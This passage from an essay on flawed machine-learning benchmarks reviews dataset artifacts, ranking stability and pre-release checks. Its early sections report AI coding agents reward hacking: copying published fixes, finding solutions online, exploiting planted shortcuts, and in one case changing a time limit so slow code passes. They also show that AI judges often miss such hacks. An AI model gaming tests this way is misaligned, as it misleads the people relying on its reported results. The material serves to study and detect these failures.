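Other studies looked at what agents do in ordinary runs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a check by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. On SWE-bench Pro, a leading model, Opus 4.8 Max, retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. It could do this because the bugs were real and somebody had already published the fixes. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access.

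How often this happens seems to vary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old runs of Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. NIST reports that the search found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a puzzle by finding the solution online, one case of OpenAI's o3 doing so, and none for the other models CAISI had tested. These were mostly older models, so the results are hard to compare with Cursor's.

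In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on whether agents take a shortcut they are free to ignore. They planted the shortcut in the data, not in the grader, so the study tests modern agents on the older kind of flaw. Each agent received training data and a public test set, and had to write a program that predicted the test values as accurately as possible. A hidden test set without the shortcut showed whether the program had learned anything useful.

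In one task, each row of data came from an "entity", such as a user or a device. The value to predict was

*y* = *β* · *x* + *b*ₑ + noise

*β* · *x* is a pattern that a program can learn from the row's 50 features, *x*. The offset *b*ₑ is fixed for each entity *e* and is unrelated to the features. The pattern and the offset each account for 40% of the variance in *y*, and the noise accounts for the other 20%. Every entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set.

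A program that learns only the pattern leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. A program that looks up the entity and averages its four known values also captures the offset, and leaves about 20% + 20%/4 = 25%. This lookup is impossible in the hidden test set because all the entities are new.

The second task hid near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest program could do better than 50% in the long run. Seven agents attempted 180 runs each, and two AI judges decided whether the final program amounted to reward hacking. On average they said yes for 57.1% of the runs:

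| | Share of runs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Entity task | 82.5% |
| Near-copies task | 72.5% |
| Coin-flip task | 16.3% |
| Without a warning | 60.2% |
| With a warning against such shortcuts | 54.0% |

Most of the warning's effect came from one agent, GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. With both sets of instructions combined, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. The low figure is partly misleading because Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

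The 57.1% includes programs that came to depend on the shortcut through ordinary optimization, because the judges' instructions counted those too, so it is not a rate of deliberate cheating. In the near-copies task, a standard method that predicts each value from the most similar training rows would exploit the copies even if nobody had noticed them, much as an image classifier can learn to rely on a tag. The basic instructions also told the agents that the goal was simply the lowest error.

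But many agents did notice. Another AI model read what the agents had written about their work in the 681 runs that both judges considered reward hacking. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 16.6%, the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the program anyway.

### Withdrawn scores and retired tests

Some organizers have responded by changing their rules. Terminal-Bench now requires a step-by-step transcript of what the agent did in every successful attempt. According to its update on leaderboard integrity, an attempt scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, for example by finding a solution online. If the people who submit the agent tamper with the test or give the agent information about specific tasks, the organizers remove the entry.

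The update describes cases of both. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The organizers removed the entry, and the company apologized publicly. QuantFlow's agent had received the test files for each task, which the company called an accident. The organizers removed that entry too but invited the company to submit a new one. In several cases, ForgeCode's agent had downloaded a solution and copied it into its own instructions. The organizers changed those scores to zero.

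Repairing a benchmark used to make old and new scores impossible to compare. Terminal-Bench has also addressed this problem, using version numbers that show what a change requires. If the organizers change the tasks or the environment, agents have to run again. If they change only the grader, for instance to close a loophole, they can regrade the old attempts. In version 4.0, the organizers removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions had become public.

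OpenAI went further and abandoned two tests within five months. On February 23, 2026, it announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that the model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mainly tests that rejected correct solutions. Every model they examined could also recall the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. Wang and colleagues say this audit found tests that *incorrect* solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues' own audit did find such loopholes in the benchmark, but they were not OpenAI's stated reason for dropping it.

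OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Again, many of the faults put good systems at a disadvantage. But some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 4.1%.

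The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In another case, METR, an organization that tests AI models, refused to stand behind GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on long tasks, according to the blog post *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* (2026).

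### Reading the transcript

Researchers couldn't see how a 2007 image classifier had identified a horse until they invented heat maps, which they then had to interpret. An agent leaves a record in words and commands, and if it looked up the answer, the record usually shows where. Many loopholes are therefore much easier to detect than the tag was, provided that someone reads the transcripts.

CAISI found manual review of transcripts too slow, especially for long tasks, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss cheating that happens only occasionally. Evaluators therefore increasingly give the transcripts to an AI judge.

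Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can combine this with repairs. Poolside tested its two coding models on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found that all four allowed some reward hacking through leftover project history or web searches. It removed the history from the affected tasks and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' organizers. It then ran a judge over all the models' attempts, added a manual review, and found no significant reward hacking.

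This is more than most contestants in the older cases did. But Poolside was checking its own results. It used a judge built to find these particular strategies, and the report doesn't give the judge's error rate. Poolside also took most of its rivals' scores from their own announcements. If those rivals had used the unrepaired tasks, the comparison may have been unfair to Poolside's models.

The judges' accuracy depends on the work they are judging. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which used programming-contest problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the clear problems and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. But several judges missed reward hacking on a problem with a faulty test. The researchers expect judging to be harder on larger programs with less definite goals, and cite another study that found judges substantially worse on SWE-bench.

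Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) got much worse results in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They had an AI model write realistic transcripts of coding work, some with subtle reward hacking, and had three software engineers check them. Of the 517 transcripts they kept, 268 contained reward hacking. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

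The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the score as macro-F1. On a set this evenly mixed, random guessing would score about 50%. If that definition is right, the best judge did no better than guessing when it read transcripts one at a time. The examples were meant to be hard, so judges may do better on ordinary runs.

The judges had the most trouble when they had to understand the purpose of the work rather than spot a suspicious piece of code. In one transcript, a program is too slow, and the agent changes the time limit. Each command looks harmless, so a judge has to realize that the user wanted a faster program. The human reviewers handled both kinds of case well.

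Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. In the BaitBench study, the two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, but each matched the human verdict in only 19 of 25 deliberately difficult cases. The judges also had the advantage of seeing each program's score on a hidden test set that Prasad and colleagues had built themselves. Most benchmarks have no such set.

Transcripts are least useful when the answer comes from the model's memory. OpenAI noticed one such case because GPT-5.2 wrote, while working on a task, that a setting had probably appeared in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task description didn't mention it. If the model had used the setting without comment, the transcript would have looked like good work. To search for such memories more systematically, OpenAI had another model question three models about every task in SWE-bench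 Verified, using different approaches over 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized.

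## Did the flaws make the measured progress unreal?

If accidental cues raised the scores, some of the improvement that researchers reported may not have been real. The best defense of benchmarks is that a flawed dataset can inflate scores and still rank methods correctly, which is all a benchmark has to do for researchers to keep the better methods and build on them.

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that benchmarks drove a decade of real progress despite their flaws. He agrees with all the usual complaints, including that researchers build models that exploit artifacts. But he explains the progress by noting that models rank in much the same order from one dataset to another, even though a model's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

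In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) illustrate the idea with two copies of a benchmark with different shares of random labels. If a share *r* of the labels is random and there are *k* classes, a model with true accuracy *a* scores about (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*/*k*. With 1,000 classes and half the labels random, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score about 45% and 40%, so both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks higher. The defense works if real flaws, like random labels, affect every model in the same way.

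### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019 researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test pictures for almost ten years, and many suspected that the models had become fitted to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, they took 2,000 new pictures from the same source. For ImageNet they took 10,000 Flickr photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals and had crowd workers check them using the original instructions.

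Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Old test photos | New test photos | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vector model | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

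On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new photos was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points. A gain of 10 points on the old photos therefore became a gain of about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was larger, 1.69. If the later models had mainly been adapting to the old photos, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new photos by about the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

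Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mostly to slightly harder photos. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed how those photos got in, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had matched new photos to old ones by the share of crowd workers who accepted the label, usually with about ten workers per photo. With so few workers, a doubtful photo sometimes gets a high share by chance. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful photos than ImageNet did, so more of its high shares were due to chance. When 40 workers judged each photo, they accepted 85.2% of the labels on the old photos and 80.7% on the new ones. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

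Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison, because the public leaderboard and the final ranking usually use two random parts of the same test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores on the two parts in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was under two percentage points in either direction. The other five had very small test sets or a split that was not properly random.

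In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked whether the rankings had held up too. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyze rankings in this study because chance alone can reshuffle many entries with nearly equal scores. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), no earlier study of overfitting had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set.

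### How far the rankings carry

Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. ImageNot has 1,000 classes that differ from ImageNet's, with 1,000 pictures each. They used a program to choose the pictures by their captions, without human checks. They then trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets, with similar relative gains.

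The ranking of models held up less well on practical tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as detecting eye disease or diseased cassava leaves. On four of the six, designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no improvement. Among models scoring above 70% on ImageNet, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of at most about 0.05 points on these four tasks. The eye-disease task still had room for improvement, since more varied training images and other changes raised the scores. ImageNet may therefore be a better guide to performance on other pictures from the web than on pictures from clinics or farms.

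In language research, *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared how 32 benchmarks ranked 20 methods. Any two of the six main human-written benchmarks put about 85% to 97% of the pairs of methods in the same order. This agreement supports Hardt. But an artificial benchmark with no natural language also ranked the methods much as the human-written ones did, so a benchmark can evidently rank methods correctly without testing the skill in its name. This doesn't hold for every artificial benchmark, since bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated stories, ranked the methods quite differently.

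Hardt himself thinks the defense is weaker for today's language models. Developers train them on different, often undisclosed material, so a worse model may win because its training included more data relevant to the test. He suggests training every model on the same test-relevant data before comparing them. On benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top.

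### New pictures with the old cue

Stable rankings on a new test set are good evidence against overfitting to particular test pictures, but much weaker evidence against reliance on artifacts, because a new set collected in the same way can contain the same artifact.

In the horse contest from the first section, system A recognized 70% of all horses, and system C added the tag rule to reach 82%. If 40% of the new horse photos also carry the tag, the scores don't change. If only 20% do, C falls to 76% and A stays at 70%. An evaluator would see accuracy drop but C still win, much as Recht and colleagues did, even though C is no better than A on untagged photos.

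The Kaggle comparison is even less able to reveal such a cue, because its two parts come from a random split. ImageNot is a harder test, since quirks of ImageNet's photos may not recur there. But each design was retrained on the new pictures and could learn their accidental cues too. A design that is good at finding any useful pattern, including a watermark, might therefore lead on both datasets.

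Researchers have also compared models on data chosen to differ from the training data. In many such tests, models that are more accurate on the old data are also more accurate on the new data, and people have taken this as a sign that harmful cues are rare. Salaudeen and several colleagues dispute this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that many of these tests never change the cues in a way that would hurt a model relying on them.

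Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the usual pattern reverses and models with higher accuracy on the old data do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of a test set. Because the groups were selected for this reversal, their size doesn't show how often a user would meet the problem.

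Wrong labels can make a cue more harmful. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose color hinted at the label, then tested models on digits where the color was less informative. Models that did better on the original data also did better on the new digits when few of the original labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were. RVL-CDIP, the collection of tobacco-company pages, has both a cue, in its stamped codes, and many wrong labels.

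### When a cue changes the order

Suppose two systems would score *s*₁ and *s*₂ without a cue, and the cue adds *b*₁ to the first score and *b*₂ to the second. If the first system is better, it still ranks higher as long as *s*₁ − *s*₂ is larger than *b*₂ − *b*₁. A cue can therefore raise both scores a lot without changing the ranking if it helps the systems about equally, but even a small boost can reverse the ranking if only the weaker system gets it and the scores were already close.

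On RVL-CDIP, Donut beat LayoutLMv3 by 0.4 points but relied far more on the codes stamped on the documents. When Larson and Leach painted over the codes, LayoutLMv3 led by 8.5 points. In the Story Cloze contest, the winning team would have placed fifth without using the style of the endings.

When Chettri and colleagues removed the silences from both the training and test recordings in the 2019 ASVspoof replay data, their three detectors still ranked in the same order. For computer-generated speech, however, trimming the silences removed most of the differences between Müller and colleagues' three larger networks.

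The PASCAL VOC tag probably did little harm to the overall comparison. Even if it raised the Fisher vector model's horse score by 20 points, that would add only one point to the model's average over 20 classes, which was twelve points below the neural network's. The earlier test on the 2006 photos, where methods largely kept their order, is also consistent with little harm overall. On horses alone, the tag may have made progress look smaller than it was, because it helped the older type of model keep up.

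### Results that should be discarded

A stricter view is that a result obtained through an artifact should not count, even if the ranking holds up. The clearest example is Niven and Kao's finding that BERT's apparent skill at understanding arguments disappeared once the cues no longer helped. Another is the second task of KDD Cup 2008, where the winners' huge margin came from the patient ID numbers.

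A ranking can be reproducible and still be wrong. The blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) describes how Kapoor and Narayanan checked studies that predicted civil wars. Four of the studies reported that machine learning had beaten logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the rankings but also found errors, including leakage. Once the leakage was removed, the newer methods no longer had a large advantage. Political scientists who trusted the rankings would have switched methods for no good reason.

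These cases justify discarding particular claims, but not all the work done on a flawed benchmark. BERT's result on the argument task was worthless as evidence of reasoning, but BERT was a real advance on many other tasks. The Story Cloze winners' language model scored 67.7% without the style features, and that result still has some value.

### Is context a legitimate cue?

People who build systems for practical use tend to judge a cue by whether it will be present when the system is used. If nearly all boats are on water, a system that looks for water is using sound evidence, as people do. Others object that a benchmark named after a skill must test that skill. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a system that has seen cows mostly on grass and labels any animal on grass a cow. Such a system might do well on most farms without having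 learned what a cow looks like.

It isn't enough that a cue will still be available when the system is used. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives the examples of snow behind wolves and rulers beside malignant skin lesions. Snow is part of where some wolves live, but a ruler may be in the picture because a doctor already found the lesion suspicious. Clinics will go on using rulers, so the cue would be available, but a system that relies on it only repeats the doctor's suspicion and doesn't help a patient who photographs a mole at home.

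The skill standard is also hard to apply because there is no agreed definition of a skill such as recognizing images. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, and they address it by examining construct validity, which is whether the evidence supports the meaning people give to a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks. It asks researchers to state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions, and one false assumption can be enough to invalidate the conclusion.

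For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find much better support for conclusions about rankings than about scores. One weak assumption is that the metric measures success at the task. A system may give five labels per photo and gets the point if any of them is right, so the answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full credit for a photo of a miniature schnauzer.

The same method separates three cues that people often treat alike:

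| Cue | Works on new data from the same source? | Works on data from elsewhere? | Enough to show the named skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water around boats | Yes | Usually, but not for boats on land | No |
| Length of silence in speech | Yes | Unreliable | No |
| Photographer's tag on horses | Yes | No | No |

All three support the modest conclusion that a system will do well on more data of the same kind. They differ in what matters when deciding whether to use the system. If it relies on water to recognize boats, the decision depends on where it will be used, as in the harbor example from the first section, and on how serious it would be to miss a boat.

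Silence before speech is common in genuine calls, but checking for it gives little protection because a fraudster can easily add a pause. The tag fails because other photographers' pictures of horses don't carry it.

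## Which checks of the data would expose flaws before a competition opens?

It is easiest to look for accidental cues in the data before a contest opens, when only the organizers have the data and no team has built a system around such a cue. Yet when Schlegel and colleagues surveyed 75 language datasets in 2020, they found no information about possible cues for 36 of them.

*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how flaws went unnoticed in SpaCE2021, a Chinese test of spatial reasoning. Its creators had checked mainly that their annotators agreed on the labels. They noticed the shortcut cues only when simple models did as well as people on questions that should have been hard.

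### Baselines that should fail

An organizer can start by training a simple program on information that shouldn't be enough for the task. For photos, this could be the file size, the date and a narrow strip along the border. For recordings, it could be the length, the volume and the first tenth of a second. For questions with several parts, the organizer can train the program on only some of the parts, which is called a partial-input baseline.

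If a program that sees only part of each question scores higher than chance would explain, the organizers should delay the release until they know why. On 1,000 questions with two options each, a program that guesses will score above 54% less than 1% of the time. How far the score is above chance also matters. A contest is still usable if the program scores 55%, but in the Story Cloze contest a classifier that saw only the endings came within three points of the winner.

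Many new benchmarks have no training data for such a baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, get around this by dividing the test questions into five parts. They train a language model on four parts, giving it the text and the right answers but no pictures or videos, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds they have a score for every question from a model that never trained on it. They compare this with the same model's score before the training:

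| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they require the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (questions that require specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

(The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit.)

The model had learned patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Books are the correct answer to 60 of 64 CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer.

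Asking a model the questions without the pictures, and without training it first, is a weaker check. The scores were 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, which makes the two look about equally sound, but training added 13.6 points on the first and only 5.4 on the second. A high score without training can also come from general knowledge. That is probably how GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, since there was little to learn from the other questions.

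The check took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Repairing the benchmark was harder. Brown and colleagues wrote rules that removed 54% of the questions. The score of a model trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. But the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about directions and only 2% of the easy ones, so the new version tests a different mix of skills. Removing questions can also create new cues, so organizers should repeat the check after each repair. Brown and colleagues had not yet done so for this version.

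### Cues that need both parts

A partial-input baseline can fail completely on a dataset full of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two altered versions of SNLI. In the first, each sentence pair appears three times, each time with a different label, and the premise is replaced with the label itself. A hypothesis-only program is given the same sentence with all three labels and can only guess, while a program that also receives the premise can be right every time.

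A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so in the second version they hid the label in two code words, one in each sentence:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

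Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word is any use alone. Together they always give the answer.

Nobody would build a real dataset like this, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the original SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" correctly changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, probably because children in the training sentences tend to smile at cameras.

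Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. The label is debatable, since people do smile at cameras, but a system that answers this way has not understood the premise. An organizer can test each part of a question and a few combinations, but can't think of every combination in advance. A score near chance therefore rules out only the cues that this program could have learned from the data it was given.

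### Counting every feature

Another check is to test features one at a time. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) tests whether each word in a dataset appears with one label more often than chance would explain. The same test works for any feature that an example either has or lacks, such as a double space.

Suppose a feature appears in *n* examples, and *k* of these have a certain label. The observed share is *p̂* = *k*/*n*. If the feature had nothing to do with the label, each example would have that label with probability *p*₀, which is 1/3 for three equally common labels. The count *k* would then average *np*₀, with a variance of *np*₀(1 − *p*₀). Dividing by *n* gives a share that averages *p*₀, with a standard deviation of √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*). The z-score is the distance between the observed share and chance, measured in standard deviations:

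*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

The word "not" in the argument task, which pointed to the right warrant in 61% of about 1,261 questions, is a good example. With two options, *p*₀ is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5/√1,261 ≈ 0.014, so

*z* ≈ (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.014 ≈ 7.8

Luck would almost never produce such a value, and the organizers could have calculated it before the contest, but only by using all the data. On the test questions alone, the share was 52%, and *z* would have been about 1 at most.

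When an organizer tests thousands of words, a few will look suspicious by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so Gardner and colleagues divide their accepted risk of a false alarm, 1%, by 28,000, which gives a threshold of about *z* = 5. At that threshold, a word that appears 100 times is suspicious if it occurs with one label about 57% of the time, compared with 41% for a word that appears 1,000 times and 34.1% for one that appears 100,000 times.

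A share of 34.1% is hardly better than the 33.3% expected by chance, so a high *z* alone should not stop a release. In a large dataset, even slight habits will push *z* past the threshold. Gardner and colleagues model such a habit by assuming that a person rejects some fraction *r* of the examples that combine a word with the "wrong" label. With two labels, the word then appears with the other label in 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples. If *r* is 10%, that share is 52.6% however much data the person collects, but *z* keeps growing and passes 5 at about 9,000 examples. An organizer should therefore also check the size of the imbalance, and worry most about words that are both common and heavily skewed toward one label.

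The count takes minutes, but it covers only the features on the list. If the photographer's tag was on a fifth of the 287 horse photos in the 2007 training set and on no other photos, its *z* would have been about 31, but the count would have shown this only if someone had thought to list tags as a feature.

The test also rests on the strong premise that in language understanding "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent reader knows "amazing" can be sarcastic or follow a "not", so the word alone should not reveal whether a review is positive.

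Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this test treats very different words alike. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, and one writes "the pizza was amazing." Both "pizza" and "amazing" will be associated with positive reviews, so the test will flag both. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. The link between "pizza" and praise could disappear with other reviewers, while "amazing" would lose its link only if its meaning changed. The counts can't separate the two cases, so someone who knows the task has to. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that words like "amazing", which do affect the label, are the more common kind in language tasks.

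Eisenstein's objection is convincing, but the test is still useful for finding words to investigate. The objection is also a reason against changing the data until every word passes. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data passes the test. But a system can memorize the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". If the organizer also balanced every combination of words, the system would have nothing left to learn.

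### Data from a second source

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a game in which players guess which of 12 well-known image collections a photo came from. This should be hard, because most of the collections were meant to be varied. But most people in the researchers' laboratories got more than 75% right on a set of especially typical photos. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 photos from each collection got 39% right on ordinary photos, compared with 8% for guessing. Even when given only cropped images of cars, it picked the right one of five collections 61% of the time. One collection, for example, had mostly side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

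An organizer could run the same test within a single dataset by checking whether a system can recognize which source each example came from. If some sources contain more horses or more cancer cases than others, the system can use the source to help predict the label. The KDD Cup winners did much the same when they identified a patient's group from the image measurements.

Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. For cars, the mean average precision fell from 53.4% when the training and test photos came from the same collection to 27.5% when they came from different ones. They recommended running such tests on every new collection to find the main problems early and "not years after the dataset has been released."

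One of the six was the 2007 PASCAL VOC collection with the tagged horses, and it did comparatively well. The car classifier trained on it scored 35.2% on VOC photos and 32.6% on the other collections, and the person classifier scored higher on the other collections than on VOC. But Torralba and Efros tested only cars and people, which all six collections contained. An organizer has to run the comparison for every class to catch a cue like the tag.

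A fall in the score can also mean that the second source is harder or defines the class differently. Torralba and Efros point out that a system trained only on the backs of racing cars can't be expected to recognize a family sedan from the side. If the score for one class falls much further than the rest, that would be a sensible reason to delay a release. The check takes little work if a suitable second collection exists and much more if someone has to label one. It can't detect a cue that both sources share. On MultiNLI, for example, Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only network did as well on unfamiliar kinds of text as on familiar ones.

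Organizers can also borrow only the negative examples from other collections. For boats, Torralba and Efros recommend including many pictures of water without boats. When they added other collections' negatives to the PASCAL VOC test, the detection score fell by 16% for cars and 21% for people. To expose the tag this way, the organizers would have needed pictures that had the tag but no horse.

### Small edits that change the answer

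A contrast set is a group of test examples that experts have edited slightly, usually to change the right answer. Most of the accidental cues remain after the edit, so a system that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer. This check works even if the editors don't know what the cues are.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten language datasets. Each set contains an original test example and edited versions of it. One original example pairs two photos with the true statement that one of them shows two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, a leading system's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. The system got the original and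 all its edited versions right in only 39% of the sets.

The edited examples might have been harder, so the researchers took four of the tests themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the systems. A gap this large between people and systems is a good reason to hold back a dataset. But a small gap doesn't prove the data is free of flaws, because the editors can try only a few changes to each example.

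Most edits took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise the dataset's creators to make them before release, without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses.

Editing can also create cues, as when crowd workers added "not" to warrants in the argument task. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues conclude that edits should change the label about half the time for any given word. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and almost no suspicious words remained in the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were as lopsided as the originals.

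In the PASCAL VOC contest, the organizers could have painted out the horses in 50 test photos and left everything else in place. About ten of the photos would have carried the tag. If a system still reported a horse in those ten, the organizers would have had a reason to look for what the photos had in common. Editing the photos would have been slow in 2007, but worth doing to avoid nine years of misleading horse scores.

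### Letting a program choose the hard examples

Adversarial filtering automates the search for easy examples. An organizer trains classifiers on part of the data, removes or rewrites the examples in the rest that the classifiers answer easily, and repeats this until few easy examples are left. *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced the test of that name, used a new classifier in each round to find wrong endings that were easy to spot, and replaced them with other machine-written endings.

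Filtering can remove real artifacts. In *Competency Problems*, a version of the SNLI training data limited to ambiguous examples had far fewer suspicious words than a random sample of the same size. But filtering removes only the cues that the filtering model can detect. According to Schwartz and Stanovsky, the best early score on HellaSwag, a filtered dataset, was 47%, and within about two years a larger model reached 93%.

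The method also introduces flaws of its own. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) notes that in SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, people wrote the right endings and a language model helped write the wrong ones, so a system might learn to tell human writing from machine writing. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) criticizes HellaSwag for nonsensical text and for questions with either no good ending or several.

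Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering affects a ranking of models. They filtered the evaluation data of four language benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining data. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

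The order of the models depended heavily on which one was used for filtering. Almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. On the two benchmarks where the researchers could check, stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be difficult, but others may have the wrong label. Organizers who filter this way risk replacing an accidental advantage for some systems with an accidental penalty for others. It is safer to use the filter to find easy examples and then have people read them to see why they are easy.

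### The checks applied to known cases

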